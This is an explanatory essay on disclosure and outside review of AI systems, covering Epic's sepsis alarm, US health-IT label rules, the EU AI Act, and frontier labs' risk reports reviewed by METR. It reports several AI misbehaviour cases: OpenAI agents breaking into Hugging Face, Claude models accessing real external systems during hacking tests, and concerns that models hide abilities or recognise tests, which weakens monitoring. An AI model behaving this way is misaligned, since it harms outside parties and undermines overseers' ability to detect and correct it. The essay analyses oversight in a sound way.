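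None of them has given up on the method. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company said that its monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that it now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. It also says that the decline makes it important to develop other ways of auditing models besides reading their reasoning. OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in tests. It has said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

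## What developers disclose: a sepsis alarm and a frontier risk report

OpenAI's published test results are the main reason outsiders know that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. For most AI systems, the developer's documents are the only transparency buyers get. These documents can warn a buyer where a system is likely to fail, but they help only if the figures also hold for the buyer's own patients or customers and someone acts on them.

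### Datasheets and model cards

Manufacturers of electronic components supply datasheets that state what each part can withstand. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed the same for training data. Its template has the seven headings mentioned earlier, from the motive for collecting the data to its maintenance. One question is whether the data identifies groups of people, for example by age or gender, and how many people belong to each.

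*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposes a short document to accompany a trained model. A model card names the developers and the version, lists intended and unsuitable uses, describes the training and test data, and reports performance separately for different groups. The separate results can reveal a fault without explaining how the model works. A card that reported results by age would show that the hypothetical pneumonia model was usually wrong about the oldest patients, but the developer decides which groups to report.

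There is some evidence that such documents influence their readers. Karen Boyd (2021) gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud as they worked. The 11 who also had a datasheet raised ethical problems earlier and more often. The groups were small, and of the five steps, the study provides evidence that datasheets help with recognising a fault but not that they help with repairing it.

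Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) studied about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out the sections on limitations and evaluation, which a cautious user would need most. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models whose cards were poor or missing, and weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. Documentation may therefore affect which models people choose, but the rise in downloads doesn't show that they chose safer ones.

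### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes one of the most widely used electronic record systems in the United States, released a model to warn hospitals about it. The model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high score triggered an alert. It was a form of logistic regression, which an expert can read directly, but it was proprietary. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it widely.

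In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic's internal documentation gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the model's advantage over guessing was at most half of what Epic had reported.

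In the same study, the model flagged 33% of patients who had sepsis and wrongly flagged 17% of those who didn't, according to Patient Safety Solutions, a patient safety consultancy. At those rates, in 1,000 hospital stays, 70 of them with sepsis, it would correctly flag about 23 patients, miss 47 and wrongly flag 158. Staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. They would have recognised many of those cases without the alarm, which caught sepsis that clinicians had missed in only 7% of the patients with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

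Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which would produce more false alarms. This defence is weak because a low threshold should also catch more real cases, yet the model missed two thirds of them. A higher threshold would have missed at least as many. The choice of threshold also can't explain the poor AUC, which covers all possible thresholds. Epic's better reply cited a study of 11,500 patients in which use of its system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. If the system caused that reduction, the alarm may be worth having even if it is inaccurate.

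The two sides had also measured different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, whereas the researchers used clinical signs. Hospitals differ in how they bill, and a bill doesn't show when the sepsis began, which is what matters for an early warning.

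The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards may be right but give them no new information. Epic's accuracy figure could be correct and still mislead a hospital that wanted to treat sepsis earlier. A buyer who knew how sepsis was defined and which inputs the model used could have suspected this before installing it.

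Even an independent test's result may not apply elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that this version scored between 0.47 and 0.83 in outside tests. The highest score is as good as Epic had claimed, and the lowest is slightly worse than guessing.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the new version learned from a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. These changes closely match the critics' objections, though that doesn't prove the criticism prompted them.

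Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, and it did better than the original in all four. Epic had given the researchers its own AUC figures of 0.83 to 0.86 in a video meeting. This time the figures were about right, although results still differed between hospitals. The table uses a threshold for each health system that catches 60% of cases.

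| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who develop sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The numbers in the last column are so high because the model rescores patients every 15 minutes and can flag the same person many times. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts, which reduces the burden but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

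No single label could give every hospital the right threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would have missed more patients. The test also excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. An alarm that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

The new version's accuracy may also be slightly overstated. Hospitals were already using it, so an alert could have led a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the study then used to identify sepsis. The researchers found no change in how often hospitals recorded sepsis, which makes a large effect less likely.

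The sepsis case is fairly good evidence that outside measurement can lead to a better product. But hospitals measured the tool's performance using their own patients' records, and Epic's disclosures contributed little. The effect on buyers is less clear. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them first.

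### A federal label, added and removed

The US government tried to give hospitals better information through its certification of health record software. Certification is voluntary, but certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. The certification rules already required disclosure of a few facts about decision-support tools, such as who had developed and funded them. The HTI-1 rule added many more for predictive tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives a deadline of 31 December 2024 and says that users had to be able to open a plain-language description within the software.

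The rule covered 31 items, including a tool's intended use, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance. It also required developers to manage their tools' risks. A hospital could therefore have asked the questions that exposed the weakness in Epic's first model, but a card with only the developer's own accuracy figures would still have looked reassuring.

A later rule, HTI-5, ends these duties. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes the original proposal, which would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14, but it still drops the model cards and the risk management requirement, effective 28 December 2026. The health department estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion.

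Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a physician's essay, sets out the government's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, compliance discouraged investment, and other federal rules covered the safety of algorithms. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the committees and purchasing teams that decide which tools a hospital uses.

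The government is probably right about doctors, who have little time to read documentation and often do not benefit even from explanations of individual predictions. The objection about committees is stronger, because a committee can read a card once and prevent a bad tool from reaching thousands of patients. The number of times clinicians open a card is therefore a poor measure of its value. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that officials cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. But the requirement had been in force for only about a year when they proposed to remove it. That was little time to find out whether hospitals were buying better tools, and supporters of the cards have no evidence that they were.

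Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital with its own data scientists may succeed, but a small one that depends on a single software company has less bargaining power. Many of these tools also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices. Once the duties end, federal rules will not require the developer to monitor how such a tool performs after installation.

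Checking a tool's results can reveal faults that a description of it would miss. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the pilot. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The records also showed that Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems such as late decisions, without announcing it. Part of the vendors' pay comes from the savings on denied requests, so the public has good reason to want figures that don't come from them.

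### Anthropic's risk report

A hospital can compare a sepsis model's predictions with what happened to its patients. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has not happened, so companies that build the most capable models use indirect evidence to argue that the risk is low. Anthropic published a trial version of such an argument in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on goals of their own.

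Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much more extensive, at 186 pages. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that speeds up AI research, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating for the first danger from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

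In its argument about misalignment, Anthropic first says that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It then argues that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour would probably have been detected. Even if these claims are wrong, the company argues, monitoring and other safeguards should prevent most catastrophes. It also lists reasons for doubt, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

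This structure lets readers dispute a particular claim instead of the overall verdict, but the evidence for some claims is confidential. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report and gave METR a fuller internal one.

### The same verdict for different reasons

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

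The difference matters for later models because good safeguards may also keep the risk low for a somewhat stronger model, while a lack of the necessary abilities stops being reassuring as those abilities improve. A reader who saw only the two verdicts would miss this disagreement.

The internal report also contained examples, left out of the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. But the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's own account of its models, and called their work relatively lightweight.

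For a second review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied extensive internal data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low for the models covered, those up to 15 July. But it thought Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research and might already have crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

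METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing and whether its conclusions depended on them. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

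Outsiders still learned more than they would have from Anthropic alone, and publishing everything might have sped up the development the assessment was meant to warn about.

### Whether disclosure changed anything at Anthropic

Five days after METR's November reviews, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on progress it expected from future models and said current ones had not yet shown such an effect. METR's pressure may have contributed, but the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had legal reasons to disclose risks. Declaring that a threshold has been crossed matters if the company then takes stronger precautions, but it does not make a model safer by itself.

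A series of security incidents provides clearer evidence. During tests of their hacking abilities, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company searched about 141,000 records of such tests and reported three incidents in July 2026.

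According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search had missed some relevant records, including those of a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed this in August while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases of similar severity.

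Preparing evidence for outside reviewers made Anthropic recheck work it had considered finished, which exposed a fault before the reviewers had read anything. The company also changed some of its practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Security can improve as soon as someone corrects the set-up, but it is much harder to establish whether the models have become less willing to cause harm.

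Reviews can also improve a report without changing the model. METR (2026) had assessed February and March versions of an earlier sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version. A more accurate report helps others judge the risk, but it reduces the risk only if someone acts on it.

### Assessors inside the companies

METR's work with one company could not show how the others compared. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

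Since then two companies have given evaluators more permanent access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

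OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works on an agreed subject and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Using several assessors makes it less likely that all of them will overlook the same fault. But if each sees only part of the company, they could still miss a problem that spans several parts.

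The comparison with banking has limits. A bank can't refuse its examiners, and a regulator can order it to change. AI companies invited these assessors, who can publish criticism but can't stop a release. An assessor that depends on continued access may also hesitate to offend the company, even if nobody asks it to. The November reviews suggest METR is willing to disagree in public. The embedded arrangements are too new to show whether companies will act on findings that would delay an important product.

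### What the law requires

American states have begun to require some of this disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

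Reporting deadlines help only after a developer has noticed an incident. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August. A shorter deadline would not have helped it look in the right records, but outside inspection might have. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits do not begin until 2028.

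The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of systems, from credit scoring to AI in medical devices, if it classes them as high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to give organisations using such a system instructions that state how accurate it is, what could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. The developer of a sepsis alarm would have to mention that its results vary widely between hospitals, at least if the developer knew this.

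Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and override it, and must remain aware of automation bias. The experiments with doctors suggest that awareness alone will often not be enough to prevent that bias.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where relevant. A developer can't meet this requirement just by documenting that a system is unreliable. However, the article sets no numerical minimum, so much depends on technical standards and how strictly authorities interpret "appropriate".

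Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, in addition to their rights under the GDPR. The organisation that used the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation. That organisation may know little more about the model than the supplier has disclosed, so a useful explanation can depend on good documentation under Article 13.

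These rules were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone the main requirements, including Articles 13 to 15, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, but it does cover the rules that define those systems.
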